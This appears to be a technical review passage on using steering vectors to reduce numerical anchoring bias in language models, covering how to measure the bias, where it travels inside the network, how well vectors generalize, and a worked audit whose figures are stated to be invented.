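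Probability problems avoid both difficulties because the correct weight for the number in the prompt can be calculated. Jhang's base-rate problems describe a condition and a test that detects 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of people without the condition. If 1% of people have the condition, a positive result means an 8.3% chance of having it. At base rates of 10% and 30%, the chance is 50% and 79.4%. If the model weights the base rate correctly, a line fitted to its answers against the base rates, both in log-odds, should have a slope of 1.

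Suppose steering cut the slope to 0.5 but did not change the answer at the 10% base rate. The model would then answer 23% instead of 8.3% at the low base rate, and 66% instead of 79.4% at the high one. The unsteered models in Jhang's study had slopes near 1 and small errors when they answered directly, so a drop of this size would be easy to see. Studies have to report the error along with the slope, since a model could have the right slope and still be wrong by a constant amount.

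Jhang also found a case where models copied fewer numbers but gave worse answers. The study gave four models probability problems written as stories. When the models answered on a scale from 0 to 100, they repeated a percentage from the prompt in 31% of responses. On a scale from 0 to 13, they did so in 1%, but their average error rose by 6.8 percentage points. The drop in copying may be superficial, because there was no clear change when Jhang converted the answers to percentages and counted near matches. Counting how often a model repeats a number is therefore a poor way to judge whether it has been debiased.

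### Plausible anchors and credible sources

A number's size and source can both affect how believable it is. According to Jhang, *AnchorBench* (Borjigin et al., 2026) separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones across several pathways in the prompt. Plausibility is different from the reliability of the source, since even a random generator can produce a sensible-looking value. All of Jhang's numbers were within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, so only their source varied.

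Huang, Bie and colleagues used two kinds of question, higher-or-lower comparisons and unrelated remarks, which also differ in how informative the anchor seems. These are the results for four of the eleven models.

| Model | Questions anchored by a comparison | Questions anchored by an unrelated remark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% |
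| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 33.3% | 5.0% |

The columns use different questions and thresholds, so a gap within one row means little, but the change from row to row is more interesting. The unrelated remark anchored the two smallest models and Falcon3-7B more often than the comparison did, and the reverse was true for the other eight. More capable models seem to have mostly learned to ignore a number from a slot machine while still responding to a number in a question about the same quantity.

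That response may be reasonable. People rarely ask whether a quantity is above or below an implausible number, so asking whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords gives a hint about the scale of the answer. Steering with a vector computed from comparison questions might remove the model's ability to use such hints. Researchers who want to target only anchoring can do so more reliably with numbers that the prompt explicitly describes as random.

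Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to recommend a price for a product. Each model was given a suggested price that varied in size and was attributed to an intern, a manager or a reputable consulting firm, to vary the source's credibility. Over more than 350,000 recommendations, both models gave less weight to suggestions that made little economic sense. Claude generally gave more weight to more credible sources. GPT-5.4 Mini did so mainly when the suggested price matched the one it would have recommended anyway, and otherwise responded to the price itself.

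A debiasing vector applied to Claude should preserve this sensitivity to credibility but correct its tendency to yield to repetition. After Claude had recommended a price, one follow-up message repeating the suggestion without new evidence was often enough to make it switch. Under repeated pressure, it gave in to nearly everything except the lowest price. In conversations that were still unresolved, Claude continued to reject $10, which was below the $12 production cost, 87% of the time, but it continued to reject an equally indefensible $160 only 19% of the time. Low and high anchors can therefore need very different amounts of correction.

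Cohen and Hage-Youssef repeatedly asked Claude to reconsider a price it had recommended. When they suggested a plausible but very different price, Claude nearly always either gave exactly that price or stayed near its original recommendation. Averaging the answers would make it look as if Claude gave the suggestion about half the weight, although hardly any answer did. In such a case, steering may change how often the model copies the number rather than how far each estimate moves, so researchers should look at the spread of answers as well as the index.

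The suggestions' effect on the models also stayed about the same when the researchers made the product details vague or removed the costs and target margins. A good estimator would rely more on a credible suggestion when it had less other information.

### Telling a model to ignore the number

The simplest way to stop a model from using a number is to tell it not to. Lou and Sun (2024) tried this with several GPT models in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*. According to Jhang, the stronger models still anchored when told to ignore the anchor or to reason step by step.

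The result is ambiguous because Lou and Sun's basic prompt told the model that the hints "may or may not be relevant" and asked for an educated guess based on the information provided, and some of the hints were facts or expert opinions. A model that kept using an expert's figure may have been following the request for an educated guess, or may have judged the figure to be good evidence. A test that varied the instruction and the source of the hint independently would be more informative, because ignoring a random number on request is easier to defend than ignoring an expert.

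Jhang tested an instruction to ignore a known outcome rather than a number. Jhang told the models how a situation had turned out, then asked them to predict the outcome "from the situation alone". People in this position tend to overstate how predictable the outcome was. In four model settings, the models instead rated the outcome as less likely than when they had not been told it. The average shift was −2.0 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort and −4.0 at high effort.

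This looks like overcorrection, but the instruction to set the outcome aside only partly explains it. When Jhang removed the instruction but kept the question, estimates rose by 3.9 points in Sonnet 5.5 but by only 0.9 points in Gemini at high effort, leaving Gemini's estimates about 3 points too low. Jhang also mentions the wording of the question, noisy initial predictions and the models' possible familiarity with the items as explanations.

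Having a model restate a number may reduce anchoring slightly more than telling it to forget the number. Kraishan asked seven models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell by 0.015, or about a tenth. It fell on all five test items, but the effect was just short of statistical significance. Asking a model to restate a number does not tell it to discount that number, so this method might interfere less with its use of informative numbers, though Kraishan did not test any.

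General advice was no more reliable. When Huang, Bie and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to think carefully about the question, the share of anchored questions rose by 2 to 3 percentage points in both. Having the model set a standard for its own answer and then reconsider lowered the share in Llama from 34.7% to 24.7%, but in Qwen it raised the share of questions anchored by unrelated remarks from 35% to 50%.

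Surprisingly, giving Llama useful background knowledge raised the share of questions anchored by unrelated remarks from 29% to 62%. A question counted as anchored if the answers with and without the remark differed by enough, in either direction. If only one version included the background knowledge, the measure would have counted the use of good information as bias.

These experiments all use prompting, so they don't show what a steering vector would do. A prompt can tell the model which numbers to distrust, and the model can apply that rule after reading where a number came from. A fixed vector makes the same edit whatever the source. Tak and colleagues found that the two methods can have opposite effects. The prompting studies do show how much an unsteered model already responds to the quality of a source, which is the ability that steering might damage, and their questions could be used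 to measure it.

### The pathways that carry an anchor

If irrelevant and informative numbers affect a model's answer through the same parts of the network, steering that blocks the effect of irrelevant numbers will tend to block the effect of informative ones too.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* searched the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for the parts that carry irrelevant numbers. Each of the 100 estimation questions had nine answer options, including the true answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. The prompt gave the anchor in a sentence about a slot machine. The control prompt replaced that number with a string of X's that had the same number of tokens.

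To measure the anchor's pull, the researchers subtracted the model's score for the anchor option from its score for the correct option. In every model, this difference was smaller when the prompt contained an anchor, with average drops ranging from 0.12 to 7.10.

1. Treat the model as a network in which attention heads and MLPs are connected by edges, each carrying one component's output to a later component.
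2. Run the control prompt and the anchored prompt, and record how the signal along each edge differs.
3. Multiply that difference by how sensitive m is to the edge, averaged over several points between the two prompts. This gives each edge a score.
4. Keep the highest-scoring edges as they were in the control run, and replace everything else with its value from the anchored run.
5. Measure how much of the gap in m the kept edges restore.

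The last step gives a score called faithfulness:

f = (m with the kept edges − m anchored) / (m control − m anchored).

Suppose m is 4 in the control run and 1 in the anchored run. If keeping the chosen edges brings m to 3.4, then f = (3.4 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.8, so the edges account for 80% of the anchor's effect on m.

A small share of edges, the connections between model components, accounted for much of the anchoring effect. Keeping the top 5% restored 41% to 100% of the gap, depending on the model and the anchor, while random sets of the same size restored almost nothing. Scoring whole components instead of edges worked much less well, so the anchoring signal does not seem to be confined to a few "biased" components that could be switched off.

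The edges that mattered for low and high anchors were mostly the same. About two-thirds of the top 5% were shared, and edges chosen for one kind of anchor did nearly as well on the other when the researchers averaged over all the sizes they tried. This is encouraging in one respect, because a single intervention might weaken the pull of both.

Pathways that work for both low and high anchors look more like a general route for getting a number from the prompt to the answer than like a specialised fault, so steering against them could also suppress informative numbers. The control prompt contains no number, so the method would pick out such a route whether or not it was related to bias. Most of the top edges connect one attention head to another, as one would expect if they mainly moved information between tokens.

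The experiment included only slot-machine numbers, so it doesn't show whether the model processes reliable numbers through the same edges. Repeating it with a sentence that credits each number to a reference book would test this directly. If edges chosen for random numbers also restored most of the gap for reliable ones, cutting them would damage the model's response to both. Another comparison could change only the number's source. The edges that scored highest there would be the ones that signal how much weight to give the number, and they would be a better target.

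Even if the two routes were cleanly separated, a single vector might not be able to exploit the separation, because steering also affects many components that play no part in anchoring.

The signal's location also varies by model, with the important edges starting mostly in the middle and later layers in the Qwen models and earlier in Llama. Huang, Bie and colleagues also found early effects in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using ten questions on which the model had shown anchoring. They disrupted the model's processing of the prompt, then restored the activations for one token at one layer. Restoring the anchor's activations helped only before the middle layers, and often no more than restoring those of the question's subject. If the anchor has its effect before the model has connected the number with its source, an edit at those early layers would probably affect random and reliable numbers alike.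 Neither experiment establishes when the model makes that connection.

Training can change which edges make up the pathway. For low anchors in the base Qwen model, the top 5% of edges identified in that model restored 92% of the gap, but the top 5% identified in the instruction-tuned version restored only 29%.

The number of answer options can also affect a selectivity test. With only two options, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved away from both anchors, which a researcher could mistake for overcorrection. Its results became more stable with at least five to seven options.

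### How much the anchor contributes to the answer

Another way to study how much an anchor affects an answer is to delete parts of the prompt and see how the answer changes. Valencia-Clavijo (2025) did this in *Anchors in the Machine* with six small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. The models had to estimate percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that are Asian countries, after being given a low or a high random number.

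Valencia-Clavijo divided each prompt into four fields: the scene, the comparison question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor number. The other three fields can be present or absent in eight combinations. For each combination S, the method compares the log-probability of a given answer with and without the anchor, and then averages the eight differences:

β = (1/8) Σ [log P(answer | S and anchor) − log P(answer | S)].

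A number's Banzhaf value measures how much the number contributes to the probability of a given answer, whatever else is in the prompt.

The models' expected answers usually rose with the anchor. When the high anchor was 55 points above the low one, a typical model's answer was 7.2 points higher. This is an anchoring index of about 0.13, compared with 0.36 in the original wheel-of-fortune experiment. The attribution results were much less consistent. In Gemma-2B, the high anchor usually raised the answers and also made a larger contribution than the low one. In GPT-Neo-125M, the answers rose but the contribution often fell.

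The mismatch may arise because Valencia-Clavijo averaged β over all 101 possible answers from 0% to 100%. If the high anchor doubled the probability of every answer, the average would rise by 0.69, but the answers' relative probabilities, and so the expected answer, would not change. An anchor could also shift probability from low answers to high ones without changing the average. The average measures how much the anchor raises the probability of percentage answers in general, rather than how much weight the anchor gets in the estimate.

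This score would therefore be a risky way to check whether steering had made a model neglect numbers. Comparing β for high answers with β for low answers would be a better check. Researchers could also apply the method to the field that describes the number's source. If the number's contribution to nearby answers no longer depended on whether that field contained "random generator" or "reference book", the model would have stopped taking the source into account.

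### Steering the response to the source

None of the steering experiments described here compared a model's responses to reliable and random numbers after steering it against anchoring. The closest result comes from gambling, where the payoffs are informative. Tak and colleagues steered a model with a fear vector, and it became more cautious but still gambled more as the prize grew. Steering therefore need not eliminate the response to useful numbers, but this experiment targeted fear rather than anchoring and did not test how the model treats numbers from different sources.

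Work on deference to users raises the same issue with opinions instead of numbers. A vector that makes a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer should not stop it from accepting a right one. Gupta and colleagues left out the questions where the user was right, so their experiment didn't test whether the steered models still accepted right answers.

Researchers could build a steering vector for the reliability of a number's source by taking the difference between a model's average activations after a number from a reliable reference and after the same number from a random generator. Both prompts contain the number, so the vector would not simply encode its presence. But subtracting this vector everywhere would make the model treat every number as less reliable, including the ones it should trust.

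Suppose a model gives each number a source score of −1 if the number is random and +1 if it is reliable, then gives that number a weight of 0.4 + 0.2 × score in its estimate. These figures are invented.

| Edit to the source score | Weight of random number | Weight of reliable number | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Subtract 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Subtract 2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
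| Double the score | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

As in the earlier anchor-weight example, subtracting a constant takes the same amount of weight from both numbers. Doubling the score removes the bias and widens the difference. In activation terms, this edit is

h′ = h + a(h·u − c)u,

where u is the source direction scaled to length 1, c is the midpoint between random and reliable sources, and a is the strength. Setting a = 1 doubles each activation's distance from the midpoint, while a = −1 erases the distinction altogether.

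This only works if the model represents a source's reliability along a single direction and uses that direction to weight numbers, and none of the studies above has shown that it does. The edit could also make the model give a reference book too much weight. In the example, doubling the score is an improvement only if the right weight for the reliable number is above 0.6.

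## Why results on the benchmark behind a vector overstate its effect elsewhere

Researchers usually test a steering vector on the benchmark they used to derive it, or on held-out questions of the same kind. It tends to work less well elsewhere. Some of its score comes from settings that happened to work well on that benchmark, and some depends on the wording and answer format of the questions. The vector may also capture something other than the bias it was built to remove.

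### Choosing the best of many settings

Researchers often try many layers and strengths and report the best result, which is partly due to luck. Suppose steering does nothing, a model gives biased answers half the time, and a researcher tests 93 settings on 100 different questions each. The standard error of each bias score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05. The lowest of the 93 scores will on average be about 2.5 standard errors below 0.50, or 0.38, which the researcher would report as a 25% reduction in bias.

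Huang and colleagues searched the same number of settings with the same sample size and reported reductions of 26–32%, which luck is unlikely to explain fully. They probably used the same questions at every setting, and neighbouring strengths tend to produce similar answers, so they had far fewer than 93 independent chances of a lucky score. Random vectors also lowered the bias scores at a single strength.

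When some settings really are better than others, part of the winner's lead is real. If both the true effects and the measurement errors are roughly normal, the share of its lead over the average setting that should survive on new questions is

variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of measurement error).

If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.03 and the errors have one of 0.05, only 26% of the winning setting's lead is real, on average. Testing each setting on 1,000 questions instead of 100 would raise this to 78%. Retesting the winner on fresh questions gives an unbiased estimate, as long as nobody uses the new results to choose a setting again.

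### Shared templates and topics

Held-out questions often have the same template as the questions used to build the vector. Braun, for example, built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others from the same dataset. This tests the vector on unseen questions but not on differently worded ones.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, changed the wording by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. Vectors built from the original prompts usually still worked, but on average they had less effect. To allow for prompts on which any vector would struggle, the researchers calculated

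relative steerability = effect of the old vector on the new prompts / effect of a vector built from the new prompts.

Vectors carried over better to new prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly on those prompts and on the ones used to build the vector. This could be a problem for debiasing, because a vector built from strongly anchored answers would also be applied to prompts on which the model is hardly anchored.

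A vector can also have less effect when the topic changes. *How Far Can You Steer?* built sycophancy vectors, which control how readily a model agrees with the user, from questions about either politics or language-processing research, and tested them on the other topic. Among the nine cases with a clear effect on the original topic, the median vector kept 46.5% of that effect on the other topic. In one case, steering Llama 3.1 against sycophancy with a vector built from research questions lowered the probability of a sycophantic answer by 26 percentage points on research questions but only 7 on political ones. The effect does not always shrink, since a vector built from political questions lowered the probability by 8.5 points on research questions and 3.2 on political ones.

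A steering vector can still depend on the answer template when the answer letters are balanced. Tan and colleagues randomised whether A or B marked the target behaviour, yet many vectors still worked better when one particular letter marked it. That letter differed between datasets, and in some datasets this bias explained much of the variation in steering effect. Researchers should therefore swap the letters and also report results for each letter separately.

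### From multiple choice to free text

Steering can work in free text, but it can also cause problems that a multiple-choice test would miss. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered thirteen models on summaries of conversations, news stories and scientific papers. The vectors controlled sentiment, topic and readability, but strengths above 2 in either direction damaged the summaries. The models first invented facts that suited the target property, especially when steered for sentiment, and then began repeating words.

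*How Far Can You Steer?* compared steering on two-option questions with steering on open answers. It used vectors and strengths chosen on the two-option questions to steer four models as they wrote open answers to 24 prompts per behaviour. A language model scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4, but the study did not check its scores against human ratings.

| Behaviour | Steered against it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
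|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only the sycophancy vectors worked as intended in both directions. Steering against hallucination made it slightly more common, even though the researcher had chosen the steering strengths because they reduced it on two-option questions.

A vector can also fail when a model scores prepared answers but work when the model writes its own. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested steering in two models, using prompts in which the user asserted something false and mirrored prompts in which the user asserted something true. A good vector should help the model correct the first user without making it contradict the second. On the models' scores for prepared answers, Qwen3-14B passed this test under one of two scoring methods and DeepSeek-V2-Lite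 under neither. When three people rated freely written answers, DeepSeek passed and Qwen failed. Steering raised DeepSeek's rate of correct answers to mistaken users by 17 percentage points and Qwen's by 1.6, which was indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all the answers reached a 64-token limit, so longer answers could give different results.

An anti-anchoring vector chosen on multiple-choice questions needs testing on open-ended estimates, and on long reports if people will use the steered model to write them.

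### Averages that hide opposite effects

A vector can reduce a bias on average while increasing it on many individual prompts. Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that in several datasets, steering lowered the target answer's relative score on almost half of the inputs. In Braun's thesis, which appeared online in 2026, this happened on about a third of inputs overall, and on 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Many of these drops would be too small to change the model's choice.

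Suppose a model's anchoring index is 0.3 on every question. Steering lowers it to 0 on two-thirds of them and raises it to 0.6 on the rest. The average falls to 0.2, a one-third reduction, even though the model is now twice as anchored on a third of the questions. On another task, where the two kinds of question are equally common, the same vector would leave the average at 0.3.

Better training prompts may not solve this. Braun built vectors from seven types of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples, and for every type, between 29% and 43% of inputs moved in the wrong direction. Vectors for the same behaviour performed about equally well on average, even though some were almost perpendicular, with cosines as low as 0.07. They also worked on different questions, so two vectors with the same average score can have different effects.

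When a model's estimates vary from run to run, its estimates on some questions will seem to move the wrong way under steering by chance. To count only the questions with a real reversal, an audit needs repeated answers to each one, with and without steering.

### Vectors that capture more than their name suggests

The two sets of prompts behind a steering vector may differ mostly in ways other than the one the vector is named after. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, tested this with Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. For each framework, they compared a model's activations when it was told to apply the framework with those when it was asked only for a decision and reasons. They then steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on new moral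 dilemmas, and another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it applied each framework.

Comparing a steered model with an unsteered or randomly steered one would show whether a vector makes answers more Kantian. It would not show whether the utilitarian vector does so equally well. Xu and Sun therefore used each vector as the control for the other:

specificity = ½[K(v_K) − K(v_U)] + ½[U(v_U) − U(v_K)].

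K and U are the Kantian and utilitarian scores, and v_K and v_U are the corresponding steering vectors. For example, K(v_U) is the Kantian score of answers steered with the utilitarian vector. If both vectors raise both scores equally, specificity is zero.

Telling the models which framework to use separated the scores by 0.75 to 1 on this scale. The main experiment tested steering with 18 combinations of model, strength and method of building the vector. In all of them, specificity was below 1/12, the smallest difference that Xu and Sun considered useful. At the higher strength, the two vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in a twentieth to a third of cases, depending on the model.

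The reason is that the vectors were nearly the same. Any two vectors can be split into a shared part s and a distinguishing part d:

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d.

Here d made up only 5–8% of each vector's squared length. At 6%, two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88. The shared part mostly resembled the effect of asking the model to apply an ethical framework without naming one.

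The main experiment used fairly weak steering, at most half the natural length of the difference between the prompts. Stronger steering did little to separate the frameworks. Two pairs of vectors in one model reached the useful margin, but both vectors in each pair lowered the utilitarian score, one more than the other. Vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones passed the test in all three models at twice their natural length, so the test can detect vectors that differ in effect.

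Results on the mirrored prompts in Luo and colleagues' study suggest a similar problem. In three of the four combinations of model and method for scoring prepared answers, steering improved the scores when the user was wrong and lowered them when the user was right. The vector may have captured a tendency to disagree with the user as well as a preference for the truth.

For anchoring, a researcher could build one vector from advice to ignore random numbers and another from advice to ignore reliable ones. If each vector reduced the model's response to random and reliable numbers equally, both would be vectors for ignoring numbers in general.

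### Detecting a property and changing it

A vector may detect bias almost perfectly on the benchmark it was derived from and still have little effect on behaviour. Suppose two numbers in a model's activations differ between biased and unbiased prompts. The mean difference is 2 for the first number and 1 for the second, and their variances within each group are 16 and 1. Assuming normal distributions, the best linear detector relies mostly on the second number and classifies about 71% of prompts correctly, compared with 62% for a detector that uses the direction of the mean difference. But if the model's behaviour depends on the two numbers in proportion to their mean differences, 2 to 1, steering along the best detector's direction has only 55% as much effect as steering equally far along the mean difference.

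Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two in three models:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two groups, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for that variation, which favours detection. A very large λ gives the ordinary mean difference. The researchers compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

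For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect, but for sentiment it steered about as well as the mean difference. In 59 of 60 combinations of property, model and layer (ten layers per model), the best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best detector was.

For sentiment, a direction between the two extremes steered 27–56% better than the mean difference, even on a second held-out set. But when Sadeghi and Becker matched the detection texts to the steering texts, the advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. Confirming a result on new questions is therefore not always enough, because they may share the feature the result depends on.

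High detection accuracy is weak evidence that subtracting a vector will reduce anchoring. Similarly, Walsh and Barkett's direction detected realised and paper losses but did not control bets.

### A stricter protocol

*How Far Can You Steer?* guards against several of these problems. It tested seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

1. Build the vectors from one set of questions, and choose the layer on a second set.
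2. Choose the strength with the largest effect that stays within a limit on lost accuracy in three ability benchmarks. The limits were 1, 3 and 5 percentage points, and the lower confidence bound for the change had to meet the limit on every benchmark.
3. Freeze all the settings.
4. Test the behaviour and the abilities on fresh questions, without going back to choose again if a setting fails.
5. Compare the vector with random and shuffled ones.

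Across 109 settings, the probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the questions used to select the settings and 0.124 on fresh ones. Luck in choosing settings can therefore add very little to the measured gain when the effects are large compared with the measurement error. The limits on lost accuracy were met less reliably on the fresh questions.

| Accuracy limit | Cases with a usable strength, out of 56 | Passed both fresh tests | Share |
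|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour as intended, so nearly all the failures came from the ability tests. Some of the settings that failed may have been harmless, because a strict limit needs a large test to avoid rejecting harmless edits. If an edit changes 3% of answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, with equal numbers improving and worsening, the standard error of the accuracy change is about 0.45 points, and the lower end of a 95% interval lies 0.88 points below the estimate. This harmless edit would pass on one benchmark about 61% of the time, but would pass on all three of a set of independent benchmarks only 23% of the time.

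Steering that met the 3-point limit on the three protected benchmarks still lowered accuracy on GSM8K, the arithmetic test, by 10.24 points on average. With only 64 problems per setting, the fall was clear in just 14 of 56 cases. The difference may arise because the protected benchmarks are all multiple choice, whereas GSM8K requires written working. A capability limit for an anti-anchoring vector should cover written arithmetic and open-ended estimates from the start.

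The protocol used three kinds of control. One was random vectors of the same length. Another used the original prompt pairs but randomly swapped which prompt in each pair counted as showing the behaviour. The last matched random vectors by their effect on unrelated prompts, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after steering:

KL = Σ p_before × ln(p_before / p_after).

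The sum runs over all possible next tokens. If two tokens go from 50% each to 71% and 29%, the KL is about 0.1. Matching vectors by KL matters because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts.

The average effect was close to zero for all three kinds of control. The learned vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls in 96% of settings when the controls were equal-length vectors, 84% when they were matched by KL, and 72% when they were shuffled.

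Shuffled vectors are harder to beat because they can resemble the real one. If every pair of prompts differs in roughly the same direction, the average after random swaps points either along that direction or against it. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of their 320 shuffled vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real vector. Four had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had cosines above 0.8. Shuffled vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when averaged, so researchers should compare the real vector with each shuffled one and report the cosines.

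A vector that outperforms random vectors isn't necessarily specific to its target. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, random vectors matched by KL divergence produced 26.5% of the learned vector's effect, but vectors with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the learned vector produced 73%.

### An audit of one anti-anchoring vector

In this example, whose results are all invented, a researcher builds a vector from questions about slot machines and reduces the anchoring index on those questions from 0.30 to 0.05. The researcher then fixes the layer, strength and scoring rules, and decides how much damage would be acceptable. The audit uses new questions with different wording, and random vectors matched by KL divergence. The typical error is the factor by which an estimate misses the truth, so 1.50 means 50% too high or a third too low.

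| Check | Unsteered | Random vectors | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed index, original questions | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Signed index, new questions | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| New questions with a reversed anchor | 4% | 5% | 18% |
| Typical error, irrelevant number in prompt | 1.70 | 1.69 | 1.62 |
| Typical error, no number in prompt | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.58 |
| Typical error, reliable number in prompt | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.30 |
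| Signed index, reliable number | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Prize for a 50% gamble rate, against a sure 50 | 110 | 110 | 112 |
| Arithmetic accuracy | 92% | 92% | 89% |
| Signed index, price recommendations | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The vector removes 83% of the anchoring on the original questions, 60% on new ones and 20% in a new task. Random vectors produce only a small part of this reduction, so the vector's direction matters. The average doesn't show that the steered model overcorrects on 18% of the new questions, moving away from the anchor.

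Steering worsens the model's estimates on neutral prompts, which contain no number. It also makes the model respond about a third less to reliable numbers, so those estimates get worse too. Estimates improve only when the number is irrelevant. Given these figures, steering would improve overall accuracy only if more than half of the prompts contained irrelevant numbers.

The unframed gambles raise less concern. Their chance of winning is 50%, so the model's risk premium rises only from 5 to 6. The 3-point loss in arithmetic is harder to dismiss as noise, because the standard error would be about 0.7 points if steering changed 5% of the answers to 1,000 problems.

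This vector might suit a narrow job in which most numbers in the prompts are known to be irrelevant, but it would be a poor choice for a general assistant. The researcher could try a lower strength, but would then need to repeat the audit on questions that weren't used to choose that strength.

A harmless vector can also fail an audit. If each of eight independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%. It is better to plan a larger repeat test for any failed check before seeing the results than to explain the failure away afterwards.

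### What 300 clean trials can guarantee

Testing can't guarantee that a steered model will never fail, but it can limit how often failures are likely. The researcher first has to define a failure, such as a steered estimate that is wrong by more than a factor of two when the unsteered estimate was not. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for 300 trials gives

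p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If 300 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. A single failure in those 300 trials would raise that bound to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even a 1% rate could be too high in practice, since it would mean 1,000 failures in every 100,000 uses.

The trials have to be independent. If the 300 prompts come from ten templates, and the vector fails on either all or none of the prompts in each template, the test amounts to ten trials. Ten trials without a failure only show that the failure rate is below 26%.

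Choosing the setting after seeing the results also invalidates the bound. A setting that fails on 1% of prompts has about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 300 prompts. If a researcher tries 20 such settings, each on a separate set of 300 prompts, there is a 63% chance that at least one shows no failures.

The 1% bound on the failure rate applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. Suppose 20% of real requests are of a kind the test left out, such as long financial reports. The test result is consistent with all of those requests failing, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 21%.
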